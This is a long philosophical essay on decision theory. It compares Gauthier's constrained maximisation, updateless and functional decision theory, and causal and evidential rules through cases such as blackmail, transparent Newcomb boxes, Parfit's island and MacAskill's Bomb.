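Gauthier gives a reason for treating failed threats differently from promises. Someone who made a threat believed it was the best thing to do. When it fails, she learns that she was wrong, and if she carries it out she ignores what she has just learned. The farmer who promised to help has not learned that she was wrong, because the promise led her neighbour to help her, as she had hoped.

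### Threats that nobody believes

If the neighbour in the lane knows that she follows this test, he also knows that she will drop her threat when he ignores it. If a sincere threat had a 90% chance of working, it would be worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 to her, compared with 6 for making no threat. But she knows she would drop it if it failed, so she can't sincerely make it, and she gets 6.

Gauthier objected to ordinary maximising because it prevents people from making promises that would benefit them, but his own test prevents them from making beneficial threats and also rules out some promises. Suppose returning the neighbour's help has an 80% chance of leaving the farmer with 8 and a 20% chance of leaving her with 0, and she will find out which only after he has helped her. On average, exchanging help is worth 6.4 to her, more than the 5 she gets alone. But if she is unlucky, she will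 be worse off than if she had promised nothing, so by Gauthier's test she should not help.

The neighbour can work this out. Suppose he gets 10 if she returns his help, 0 if she doesn't, and 9 if he harvests alone. A promise she will keep only if she is lucky is worth 8 to him, so he refuses it. They both lose because she won't risk ending up worse off than she started.

Gauthier's solution is to apply the test to policies. Suppose the farmer adopts a policy of making and enforcing threats, and uses it in ten disputes like the one over the lane. Nine threats succeed and bring her 90, but the last one fails. If she carries it out, her total is 92, whereas without the policy it would have been 60. Under the test, she should now carry it out, although she could get 96 by dropping it.

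Concern for her reputation would not lead her to carry out the threat, since no further disputes are coming. Gauthier's test counts benefits she has already received, so it can support carrying out a threat even in the last of a known series of dealings. In that case, the test violates Guaranteed Payoffs for threats as well as promises.

However, the policy cannot include what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat. If carrying out the last threat would cost her 1,000, her total would fall to −910, below the 60 she could have had without the policy. She would then drop the threat, so she can't sincerely make it. The same limit applies to the president, unless deterrence has brought her country benefits that outweigh the harm of retaliating. Gauthier concedes that his earlier defence of deterrence overlooked this limit.

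The move to policies makes the result depend heavily on whether the agent had a policy in mind. If she made the ten threats separately, without a policy, then under the test she should drop the last one, although her situation is otherwise the same. Followers of FDT avoid this difficulty because they can evaluate a policy whether or not anyone formed it in advance. But then they can't use Gauthier's test to avoid carrying out an apocalyptic threat, since they ask which policy was best from the earlier standpoint and do not check whether it has benefited the agent.

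Gauthier concedes that his test, like any account of rational deliberation, cannot guarantee that a person's choices will look best from every point in her life. Always following her earlier judgement may require her to carry out a plan that she now knows is disastrous, but nobody will trust her to return a favour if she always follows her later judgement.

### Parfit's coconut

Parfit thinks Gauthier's compromise still gives too much weight to the past. He argues against a version of it that concerns dispositions, but that version makes the same comparison with never having had the disposition.

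Two people are stranded on a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One tries to make the other his slave by repeatedly threatening to explode a bomb. She manages to become someone who ignores threats, which is the best way to keep her freedom. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. He will do it if she refuses.

Gauthier once accepted that it is rational for her to refuse and die, because it was rational to acquire the disposition. The later comparison allows her to hand over the coconut, since acting on her disposition would now get her killed and she would have been better off without it.

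Parfit then adds that she would have died some time ago if she had not learned to ignore threats, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Suppose her disposition has already given her two extra years of life, and she will live another forty if she hands over the coconut. If she refuses, she will have had two more years than she would have had without the disposition. That is enough to pass the test, even though she could have had forty-two, so she should refuse.

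Gauthier could say that she should have become someone who ignores threats except when ignoring them would be disastrous. Parfit replies that only a disposition to ignore all threats might have protected her, since the other person could see any exception. He adds that if we allow an exception for threats, we must allow similar exceptions for promises, which would undermine Gauthier's defence of keeping them.

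Another possible revision counts an act as rational only if it comes from a disposition that benefits the agent *when she acts*. The woman on the island should then give up the coconut, because her disposition no longer benefits her. But the farmer also stops benefiting from being trustworthy once her neighbour has helped her. It would be best for her to lose that disposition for just long enough to leave for Florida. The revised test therefore agrees with Guaranteed Payoffs about the farmer as well, and Gauthier loses the case he most wanted to keep.

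A narrower test might do better by counting only the benefits that someone gave the agent because he expected this particular act. The neighbour helped with the harvest because he expected the farmer to help him, so the farmer should still help. Nobody saved the woman on the island because he expected her to refuse this coconut, so she should hand it over. But this test would prevent Gauthier from using the nine successful threats to justify carrying out the tenth, and his policies of deterrence would fail again.

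Parfit's more general objection applies even to a version without counterexamples. Gauthier wants a theory on which being rational doesn't make people worse off. Parfit points out that if someone rewarded muddled thinking, clear thinking could also make us worse off, but we would not conclude that muddled thinking had become rational.

Gauthier answers this comparison in *Assure and Threaten*. We judge ways of forming beliefs by how well they lead to the truth, and the truth doesn't depend on how anyone reasons. He denies that single acts have a similar independent standard. An agent's aim is for her life to go well, and a way of deliberating serves that aim partly through the opportunities it gives her, such as the neighbour's help. Parfit, like anyone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs, thinks acts do have such a standard, namely how much good they will do from now on. Gauthier says he has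 found no formal inconsistency in this view, and claims only that his own account makes rational deliberation less self-defeating.

### When the demand arrives

The woman on the island was trying to protect herself from threats, and a policy of refusing them can be valuable even if it sometimes fails. Suppose a blackmailer can predict with 99% accuracy whether someone would pay him. He demands $100 only from people he expects to pay, and he always does $1,000 worth of harm to anyone who refuses.

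| Her policy | He expects payment and makes the demand | He expects refusal and leaves her alone | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $100 (probability 0.99) | $0 (probability 0.01) | $99 |
| Refuse | $1,000 (probability 0.01) | $0 (probability 0.99) | $10 |

The policy of refusing is better by $89. But if the demand arrives, she knows that paying will cost her $100 and refusing will cost her $1,000. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, she should pay. Followers of CDT and EDT also pay, because the demand has already arrived. A follower of FDT refuses and loses $900 more than she would have by paying.

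Before the blackmailer makes his prediction, a follower of CDT would spend up to $89 on a device that prevented her from paying him, provided that he would take the device into account. A law against paying ransoms could have the same effect.

Paying can be the better policy, even when the blackmailer is a good predictor. If he is right with probability q, paying costs $100q on average and refusing costs $1,000(1 − q), so refusing is better only when q is greater than about 90.9%. In the hitchhiker case, the driver needed to be right only slightly more than half the time. If the threatened harm were $20,000 and the blackmailer were right 99% of the time, refusing would cost $200 on average and paying only $99, so a follower of FDT would pay.

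Under Gauthier's test, as under Guaranteed Payoffs, she should pay if she faces only one blackmailer. Suppose she had resolved to refuse and the demand arrives anyway. Refusing would cost her $1,000, whereas without the resolution she would have expected to lose $99. But a blackmailer who foresees that she will pay will ignore her resolution. If she instead expects to meet a hundred such blackmailers, she can adopt a policy of refusing them all. This would cost her $1,000 in total on average, compared with $9,900 for paying, so when the one mistaken demand arrives she can refuse it and still pass the test. Gauthier suggests that resisting threats may be the rational policy towards people who make them.

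A follower of EDT can also lose money to someone who threatens nothing. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* describes a homeowner who thinks there is a 50% chance that her house has termites, which would cost her $100,000. A very accurate predictor emails her asking for $1,000. He truthfully tells her that he wrote because she has termites, would pay, or both. He writes to everyone in either group, and people with termites are no more likely to pay than anyone else.

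If she refuses, she was almost certainly not going to pay, so he must have written because of the termites, and her expected loss is about $100,000. If she pays, the email is no evidence either way about termites, and her expected loss is $1,000 + 0.5 × $100,000 = $51,000. A follower of EDT therefore pays. A follower of CDT refuses, since paying won't get rid of any termites. Refusing is also the best policy, because people who would pay have termites just as often as people who wouldn't, and they also lose $1,000. Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply here because she doesn't know whether she has termites.

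### Predictors as players

The predictor in Newcomb's problem forecasts what the agent will do in a situation she will face, whereas the blackmailer has to forecast how she would respond to a demand he may never make. People make similar forecasts when they bargain. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A proposer who expects the other player to reject a very unequal offer has a reason to make a fairer one.

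Defenders of policy rules can therefore model such a predictor as another player, whose best move depends on how the agent would respond. They must then specify what the predictor wants. Suppose he is a criminal deciding whether to encrypt a company's files. He gains $100 if the company pays. If it refuses, he loses $300 through wasted effort and the risk of arrest. He therefore attacks only if he thinks the chance of payment is above 75%. Attacking a company that he is 99% sure would pay earns him $96 on average, while attacking one that he is 99% sure would refuse loses him $296.

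In the model, he leaves refusers alone because a refused demand costs him something. If it cost him nothing, he could send demands to everyone, and a company that refused would lose $1,000 every time, so paying would be the better policy. In a decision problem, we can stipulate that a predictor spares people who would refuse, but when we model him as a player, we have to check whether he has a reason to spare them.

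It also makes the loss from a mistaken demand look less strange. Someone who rejects an insulting offer in the ultimatum game gives up money too, but being known to reject such offers might benefit him. Players in many games accept a loss in one situation because the strategy that leads to it does better overall.

But this doesn't show that it is rational to refuse after the attack. The standard way to solve such a game is to work backwards, as a sophisticated chooser does. Once the company has lost its files, its best move is to pay, so the criminal expects payment and attacks. A person offered one dollar out of a hundred should likewise accept it, since the alternative is nothing. Game theorists have long disagreed about whether a player should keep a commitment that no longer benefits her, and calling the predictor a player doesn't resolve that disagreement. Someone who accepts Guaranteed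 Payoffs can agree with the whole model and still say that the company should pay.

The same reasoning applies to the blackmailer. If harming someone who has refused leaves him at all worse off, he is in the president's position after the attack. Guaranteed Payoffs requires him to drop the threat, and so does Gauthier's test if he has made only one threat. A victim who knew he would drop it would refuse, so he would have no reason to make the demand. Gauthier suspects that threats might be altogether irrational in a world of fully rational people.

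The original problem avoids this by stipulating that the blackmailer always carries out his threat. He has made himself someone who enforces threats, and a follower of FDT has become someone who refuses them. If they meet because of a mistaken forecast, both lose, like the two people on the island. The advice to refuse depends on his responding to her policy. If he had irrevocably decided to make the demand whatever he expected her to do, and she knew this, her best policy would be to pay. Each would like to fix a policy that the other has to take as given, and a rule of choosing the best policy does not settle which of them will succeed.

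## Two transparent boxes: choosing by policy

The blackmailer and his victim each try to fix a policy that the other has to take as given. The predictor in Newcomb's problem wants nothing from the agent, so the case for choosing by policy is easier to examine there. But in the usual version the agent cannot see into the large box, so Guaranteed Payoffs does not apply. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1978) considered what she should do if she can see into it.

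The agent sees $1,000 in a small box and $1,000,000 in a large one. She can take both boxes or only the large one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million there because she forecast that the agent would take only the large box on seeing both full. Taking both will give the agent $1,001,000, and taking only the large one will give her $1,000,000. The agent is certain of this, so under Guaranteed Payoffs she should take both, as followers of CDT and EDT do.

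Before she looks, the agent might find the large box full or empty, so she has four possible policies.

| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the small box | Take the small box | $990,010 |
| Leave the small box | Leave the small box | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take the small box | $11,000 |
| Take both | Leave the small box | $10,010 |

The best policy has an expected value of 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010, compared with 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 for always taking both boxes.

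Yudkowsky and Soares take this version from Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real*. In Gibbard and Harper's slightly different version, as Meacham (2010) retells it in *Binding and Its Consequences*, the predictor fills the large box if she expects the agent to take only that box, whatever the agent sees. An agent who would take both boxes when the large one is full, and only the large one when it is empty, would prove any forecast wrong, so Meacham excludes such agents. An agent who would do the reverse would prove either forecast right, and Meacham assumes that a stingy predictor then leaves the box empty. To get the million, the agent must therefore be willing to leave the small box even when the large one is empty. If the predictor makes one of her rare mistakes, such an agent gets nothing.

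In Drescher's version, the predictor considers only what the agent would do if she saw a full box, so she can safely take the $1,000 when the large box is empty. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* recommends this approach in general. If a forecast depends on the agent's policy instead of her act, no agent can falsify it by reacting to what she sees, so none needs to be excluded.

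### Comparing the boxes with the desert

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that leaving the small box is precisely equivalent to paying the hitchhiker's driver. They are right about the payoffs. Adding 1,001,000 to every figure in the hitchhiker's table gives the figures for the boxes. The rescued hitchhiker who pays goes from −1,000 to 1,000,000, and the one who refuses goes from 0 to 1,001,000. Anyone left in the desert goes from −1,000,000 to 1,000, which is what the agent gets when the large box is empty. The better policy is still worth $979,010 more than the worse one, and it is still better as long as the predictor is right more than about 50.03% of the time. Adding the same amount to every outcome does not change which choice maximises expected utility, so a rule that considers only payoffs and probabilities cannot support both paying the driver and taking both boxes.

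Some philosophers still want to do that. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that these philosophers are reacting to how each story is told. One vividly evokes leaving money behind, and the other dying in the desert. Refusing to pay also means betraying someone who saved your life. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that we should not put much trust in intuitions that change so easily.

An opponent can draw a different conclusion. The hitchhiker made a promise, and the driver is $1,000 short if she breaks it, whereas nobody has a claim on the money in the small box. If people stop wanting to give up the money once we remove the promise and the debt, these were probably what made paying seem rational. By stipulation, the payoffs include whatever the promise and the debt are worth to the hitchhiker, but it is hard to ignore the promise and the debt when we judge the case. The boxes are therefore a cleaner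 test of policy rules, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the most common view is that the agent should take both.

The promise also gives the hitchhiker a chance to form a plan. Someone who came upon the two boxes unprepared would have no plan to keep resolutely and no commitment to assess by Gauthier's test, but a policy rule would still apply. Meacham points out that his rule, unlike the proposals of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen, requires no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment.

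### How a policy rule works

Under an ordinary decision rule, unlike a policy rule, the agent updates her beliefs on what she sees and then scores the acts available to her.

1. She fixes an earlier standpoint, which consists of degrees of belief P₀ that do not yet take account of what she has now observed, and utilities U.
2. She lists the policies. The act that policy π assigns to observation o is written π(o).
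3. She scores each policy from the earlier standpoint by the formula V(π) = Σ P₀(w : π) · U(w).
4. She picks the policy π* with the highest score.
5. When she observes o, she does π*(o) without scoring the policies again.

Here w is a complete way the situation could turn out, P₀(w : π) is the probability of w if she follows π, and the sum runs over every w.

Steps 1 to 4, applied to the boxes, select the top row of the table. When the agent then sees the million, she uses this observation only to find which part of the policy to carry out now. If she rescored the policies knowing that the box is full, she would take both boxes, just as the hitchhiker would refuse to pay.

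The formula values each policy on the assumption that she will follow it, which can lead to bad advice for someone who won't. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at the local bar but believes that she will start drinking if she goes. The best policy is to go and not drink, so under his rule she should go, whereas a sophisticated chooser would stay at home. Meacham concedes that his rule's verdict is counterintuitive.

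### Cohesive, updateless and functional decision theory

Policy rules differ over what the earlier standpoint is and how to read "if she follows π". Meacham's *cohesive decision theory* uses the agent's initial beliefs and utilities. Its policies, which he calls comprehensive strategies, assign an act to every decision problem she could ever face. Under this rule, she should do what she would have bound herself to do at the start if she had been able to. In the evidential version, P₀(w : π) is the conditional probability of w given that she follows π, and in the causal version, it is the probability that w would come about if she followed π.

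Wei Dai proposed *updateless decision theory* in 2009. The name refers to step 5, since the agent does not update on her observation before scoring her options. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* applies the word "updateless" to a family of rules. Updateless EDT treats the agent's policy as evidence about the outcome, and updateless CDT treats it as a cause. FDT treats the policy as the output of a procedure that may run in several places. Dai never defined his theory formally, and the paper describes it as closest to FDT.

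An FDT agent who sees a full large box asks what would happen if her procedure gave a different output for the input "full". Let q be the probability that she would take the small box if the large one were empty. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that the output "leave" is worth 990,000 + 10q and the output "take both" is worth 10,010 + 990q. With q = 1, these values are 990,010 and 11,000, as in the table. Although she can see the million dollars, when she considers taking both boxes she imagines a world in which the large box is probably empty. This calculation scores one output at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that scores whole policies, but they think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

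The updateless rules all recommend leaving the small box. They disagree about a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against a twin who reasons exactly as she does. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

| Rule | How it connects the policy to the outcome | Transparent boxes | Twin |
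|---|---|---|---|
| Updateless EDT | The policy is evidence about it | Leave the small box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | The policy causes it | Leave the small box | Defect |
| FDT | The policy is the output of a shared procedure | Leave the small box | Cooperate |

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* also describes a version of FDT that does update on observations. It cooperates with the twin but takes both boxes. The agent therefore gets the million by refusing to update, and she doesn't need FDT's special account of dependence to do so.

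Updateless CDT tells the agent to leave the small box only if her policy is a cause of the forecast. Meacham attributes this choice only to the evidential versions of his rule. He also imagines a predictor who makes the forecast before the agent is born. If nothing about the agent could have caused the forecast, a causal policy rule gives the agent no reason to leave the $1,000.

### Supposing that a procedure had a different output

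FDT requires the agent to know how the forecast would change if her procedure's output changed. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that she already has a graph of such dependences. They apply a method that Judea Pearl developed for ordinary causes, in which one sets a variable to a chosen value and recalculates everything that depends on it. Researchers can discover ordinary causes by experiment, but nobody has explained how to discover the dependences that FDT needs. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

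Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, gives reasons to think the problem is serious. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. Like MacAskill, he worries that anything follows from the mathematical falsehood that an FDT agent has to suppose. He adds that she must still believe elementary arithmetic while fully accepting a claim that contradicts it. Her degrees of belief then violate the laws of probability, and he doubts that the theorem Yudkowsky and Soares borrow to justify maximising expected utility still applies to her.

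He also asks whether her procedure, if it had a different output for the boxes, would have different outputs for other problems too. If so, FDT could require her to leave the small box because of what a different act would achieve in a different problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. But they do not know whether the conjecture is true. An FDT agent who has worked out that her procedure outputs "leave" knows that it does not output "take both", and she still has to ask what would have followed if it did.

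Schwarz wonders why the agent cannot simply suppose that she is the kind of agent who leaves the small box. She could easily be that kind of agent, so the supposition raises no special difficulty. The evidential and causal policy rules work roughly this way, so they escape the objection. Records of how people with each policy have fared are enough to apply updateless EDT. For updateless CDT, researchers could in principle assign policies to people at random and observe the results. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* concludes that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT.

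The substitute may have a drawback when the agent's policy is correlated with something that does not depend on it. In the *smoking lesion* problem, a lesion makes people both fond of smoking and likely to get cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers a variant in which the lesion affects which decision rule a person uses, and suggests that FDT should still recommend smoking. But someone who scores policies by the evidence they provide might treat a policy of smoking as a sign that she has the lesion, and needlessly give up a harmless pleasure. Many philosophers doubt that the smoking lesion problem is well defined, so it is unclear how much weight this drawback should have.

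### Precommitment and the power to bind oneself

Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for leaving the small box. One, which they also use in the hitchhiker case, is that an agent should act as she would have precommitted to act. They add that precommitting takes foresight and sometimes money, while an FDT agent needs neither. The reply from the hitchhiker case applies here too, since binding herself would have caused the predictor to fill the large box, but leaving the $1,000 only loses her $1,000.

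Someone who accepts this reply still has to explain why a rational agent should do so badly just because she had no chance to bind herself. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) blame her circumstances, writing that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind" (quoted in Meacham).

In their case *Satan's Apple*, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. The first piece is worth ½ to her, the second ¼, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting any given piece gets her a little more apple and cannot change whether she accepts finitely or infinitely many. So she accepts every piece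 and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, although refusing them all would have left her with 0. If she could bind herself, she might commit to taking the first hundred pieces and refusing the rest.

Meacham extracts a general claim from this defence, which he calls the *Binding Principle*: a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision rule if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. This excuses EDT in the transparent-box case, because a follower of EDT who could bind herself would do so before looking. But it doesn't excuse CDT in the ordinary Newcomb problem if the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, because no act of binding could then influence the forecast. The principle would therefore favour EDT over CDT, even though it was meant to protect standard decision theory.

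Meacham rejects the principle because giving the agent a way to bind herself adds options and so changes the problem. Her success in the new problem wouldn't make her bad result in the old one less troubling. Being omniscient would help her too, but we don't ignore a rule's bad advice to people who are not omniscient.

He does accept the weaker claim that a rule is not at fault if no rule could have avoided the result without binding. But cohesive decision theory avoids that result in Satan's Apple. Taking one more piece is always slightly better as long as the total is finite, so no strategy is best. Meacham allows Eve to choose any strategy that comes close enough to the limit, so she can stop at some point and stay in Eden.

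Nobody predicts Eve's choices, so a defender of standard decision theory can't say that Satan is rewarding irrationality. But her loss depends on Satan making infinitely many offers. If Satan instead expelled her for accepting a thousandth piece, she would see that this piece was the harmful one and refuse it. With the transparent boxes, the agent makes a single choice, and the harm comes from a forecast. Meacham's argument shows that being unable to bind oneself is a poor excuse for a rule that gives bad advice. A follower of CDT can agree and still deny that taking both boxes is bad advice.

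### The value of information

Another of Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments starts from the common view in economics that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off. An EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether the large box was full. An FDT agent would not, because whatever she sees, she acts as she would have precommitted to act.

This argument counts against EDT but not against CDT, because followers of CDT take both boxes with or without a blindfold. Meacham retells a case from Frank Arntzenius that shows the same contrast. The Yankees will play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it.

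A follower of EDT bets on the Red Sox whether she hears that she will win or lose, because she would rather win $2 than $1 and would rather lose $1 than $2. The Red Sox are the weaker team, so she loses $7 on average over the series. A follower of CDT ignores the predictor, since her bet has no effect on the games, and wins $7 on average by always betting on the Yankees. The follower of EDT should therefore be willing to pay up to $14, the difference between these results, for earplugs that block out the predictions.

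A defender of EDT could reply that information sometimes harms people who use it perfectly well. A hostage would rather not see her kidnapper's face, because he might then kill her, but this doesn't mean she reasons badly about what she sees. Likewise, the predictor leaves the large box empty because of how the agent would respond to seeing it full. This reply has some force for the boxes, where the prediction depends on what the agent would do with the information. It doesn't help with the baseball bets, because what the agent hears doesn't affect how the teams play, and she loses because of how she uses the information.

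### Who ends up rich

Yudkowsky and Soares think the other arguments have force because leaving the small box works. Followers of CDT and EDT will almost always see that the large box is empty, while followers of FDT will almost always see that it is full.

David Lewis had already answered a similar taunt about the ordinary problem in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). Two-boxers think they never had a choice between taking the million and leaving it, since the million was either already there or not. If one of them had taken only one box, she would have been $1,000 poorer. Gibbard and Harper gave the familiar reply that the predictor merely rewards irrationality. Meacham finds this unsatisfying because it shows only that the causal decision theorist's position is consistent. An evidential decision theorist will reply that an act that reliably brings a reward is not irrational.

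Gibbard and Harper also used the transparent boxes to argue that, because followers of EDT take both boxes there and end up poor, they should be wary of judging a theory by how rich it makes people. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same case against both CDT and EDT.

Which kind of agent does better depends on whom we compare. Suppose 1,000 people would leave the small box if they saw that the large box was full, and another 1,000 would take both. Everyone in both groups would take the $1,000 in the small box if the large box were empty.

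| | Large box full | Large box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would leave the small box | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Would take both | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

Among people who see a full box, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more, while among people who see an empty box there is no difference. People who would leave the small box have a much higher average payoff only because many more of them see a full box.

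Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But he thinks it is fairer to compare how theories perform in the same decision problem, however the agents came to be in it, and by that test CDT generally does better. He admits he can't prove his test is the right one. It amounts to separability, the principle that only what lies ahead should matter, which a defender of policy rules has no reason to accept. The average in the table does not settle the dispute either. It shows that it is better to be the type of agent who leaves the small box, but Schwarz denies that this makes leaving it rational for someone already looking at a million dollars. Global CDT, which judges acts and dispositions separately, leads to the same conclusion.

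Yudkowsky and Soares also object to the comparison behind Lewis's reply. They think that imagining the agent taking one box while the forecast stays the same means imagining her body doing something that her decision procedure did not output. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays the wrong sum. Schwarz answers that when causal decision theorists consider what would happen if she took one box, they suppose instead that her procedure did output that choice and that the predictor was wrong about her. This is possible, since the predictor is wrong one time in a hundred.

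Schwarz grants that an engineer building an agent would care about its average success. But the engineer could get good results by changing what the agent wants. An agent who cared about her twin as much as herself would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and a proud one might prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer. Both could follow CDT. A grateful hitchhiker could pay her driver and obey Guaranteed Payoffs. This solution doesn't help with the boxes, because the agent has nobody to be grateful to. Schwarz's well-designed agent would still take both boxes, which doesn't trouble him because such situations almost never arise.

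He also describes a case, *Procreation*, in which an FDT agent does worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, though he would rather live miserably than not exist. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "don't have children", he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. A follower of CDT with the same father would decide against children and have a much better life. The two choices are connected only because both men use FDT. The son's policy had no influence on his father, so the son would do better following a causal policy rule.

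A reader of Schwarz's post pointed him to a different defence of FDT. The predictor forecasts the agent's choice by considering what a hypothetical version of the agent would do. The person looking at the full box might therefore be the hypothetical one, whose choice decides whether the real box gets filled. Schwarz replies that he is certain he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

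The defence does work if the predictor runs a simulation so detailed that the simulated agent has the same experiences as the real one. A follower of CDT who saw a full box would then have to consider that she might be in the simulation. If she is, and she cares about the real agent, leaving the small box is worth about $1,000,000. If she isn't, it costs her $1,000. She should leave it if she thinks the chance that she is being simulated is more than about one in a thousand. But then she is no longer certain of her situation, so Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply, and she doesn't need a policy rule to reach this conclusion.

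### Which earlier standpoint?

Anyone who uses a policy rule has to specify the earlier time from which policies are evaluated. That time must come before the observation and, for a causal rule, perhaps before the prediction too. If an agent using a causal rule evaluates policies after the predictor has filled the box or left it empty, she will reason that no policy can change what is in it.

It is not obvious how much further back she should go. Meacham considers using the first beliefs she ever had, but finds this arbitrary. He prefers what he calls *ur-priors*, the degrees of belief she ought to have if she had no evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether there is only one rational set of ur-priors. Meacham also mentions using the initial beliefs of an ideal person in her situation.

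These options can lead to different choices. In one of Meacham's examples, the agent's first beliefs already include what is in the boxes. If the standpoint consists of her first beliefs, she takes both boxes, because she has always known the contents and leaving the small box never looked better to her. If the standpoint consists of her ur-priors, which contain no evidence, leaving the small box can still be part of the best policy.

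A similar question is which of the agent's utilities to use. The original version of cohesive decision theory uses her initial utilities, so an adult might have to act on desires she gave up in childhood. Meacham offers a second version that uses her current utilities. Because she may not remember her initial beliefs, this version also averages over those she thinks she might have had.

People often ask Meacham why anyone should act on her initial beliefs when she has better ones now. He replies that the question assumes that the reasonable act is the one that maximises expected utility by her current beliefs, which a defender of policy rules denies. This reply shows that the rule is consistent. His positive reason for adopting it is that we are justified in accepting such a rule to the extent that its verdicts are intuitively right. The transparent boxes therefore give the rule little support,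 since most people's intuition is to take both.

Poor initial beliefs often do no harm, because the agent can choose a policy that depends on later evidence. Suppose she at first thought the predictor was no better than a coin toss. She would then value taking both boxes at $501,000 and leaving the small one at $500,500. If she later sees a long record of correct forecasts, she can follow the policy "leave the small box if the record is good". This policy would be best even by her initial beliefs, as long as she would have treated a good record as a sign of accuracy.

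Sometimes, however, a policy's value comes from a possibility that she has since ruled out. Suppose she once thought there was a 1% chance that there was a rich eccentric who forecasts people's choices and gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would burn $1,000 on learning that he didn't exist. She has now learned that he doesn't exist. By her initial beliefs, the policy of burning the money is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 − 0.99 × 1,000 = $9,010, so she should burn it, even though she is certain that nobody was ever going to reward her. If she updated on what she has learned, she would keep the $1,000.

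Meacham could answer that her 1% was unreasonable and that she should use her ur-priors instead. But burning the money is still the better policy if those priors give the eccentric a probability above about one in a thousand, and it is unclear how she could find out whether they do.

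## The bomb in the box: is Guaranteed Payoffs a constraint on every rule?

The agent who burns $1,000 because of an eccentric who never existed loses only money. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes a case, *Bomb*, in which a follower of FDT gives up her life in much the same way. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left box is free, but it contains a live bomb, and she will slowly burn to death if she takes it. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to find out which box she would choose. The predictor put a bomb in Left if she forecast Right, and put nothing there if she forecast Left. She makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) forecasts. She left a note saying that she forecast Right and put the bomb in Left. The agent has a happy life, nobody else is left in the universe, and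 no one will ever predict her choices again.

Followers of CDT and EDT pay the $100. According to MacAskill, a follower of FDT takes Left, reasoning that if her procedure output "Left", the simulation would have output "Left" too, so there would be no bomb and she would save $100.

MacAskill finds this advice much more implausible than even the worst advice that CDT or EDT gives. He also uses the case to show that FDT violates Guaranteed Payoffs. He argues for the principle by saying that we need expected utility theory when we are unsure what our acts will bring. An agent who is certain has no use for the theory and should choose whichever option has the highest payoff.

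A defender of policy rules starts with the odds. Suppose the forecast is about what the agent would do if she saw the bomb, and let D be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad for her as dying.

| What she would do on seeing the bomb | Cost if the forecast is right | Cost if the forecast is wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | $0 | D | D ÷ 10²⁴ |
| Take Right | $100 | $0 | Almost exactly $100 |

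Taking Left is the better policy unless D is more than $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the world's annual output. If she would accept a one-in-a-million risk of death for $10, D is $10 million, and the policy of taking Left costs her $10⁻¹⁷ on average.

Someone who thinks that no amount of money could make up for her death would take Right even under a policy rule. But then she could not accept even the small risk of crossing a road to collect $100. The case also works without a death. Suppose the predictor is wrong one time in a hundred and the bomb would only destroy $5,000 worth of property. The policy of taking Left costs $50 on average and the policy of taking Right costs $99, so someone following a policy rule takes Left even when she sees the bomb, and loses $5,000 to avoid paying $100. With these numbers, Bomb has the same structure as the blackmailer's demand.

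### What the simulation saw

MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent saw. A commenter under his essay points out that the right choice under a policy rule depends on this.

Suppose the simulation saw an empty left-hand box. The agent can then adopt the policy of taking Left if the box is empty and Right if it holds a bomb. The simulation takes Left, the predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent almost always pays nothing. If she sees a bomb, the predictor has made a rare mistake, and she pays $100. No policy does better, so FDT recommends this one, which satisfies Guaranteed Payoffs. In 2026, a commenter on LessWrong, the forum where many of FDT's defenders write, asked why a follower of FDT wouldn't simply take Left unless she saw evidence of a bomb, and in this version of the case she would.

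Suppose instead that the simulation saw the bomb and the note. Then, as with the transparent boxes, the agent may be the simulation herself, so Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply.

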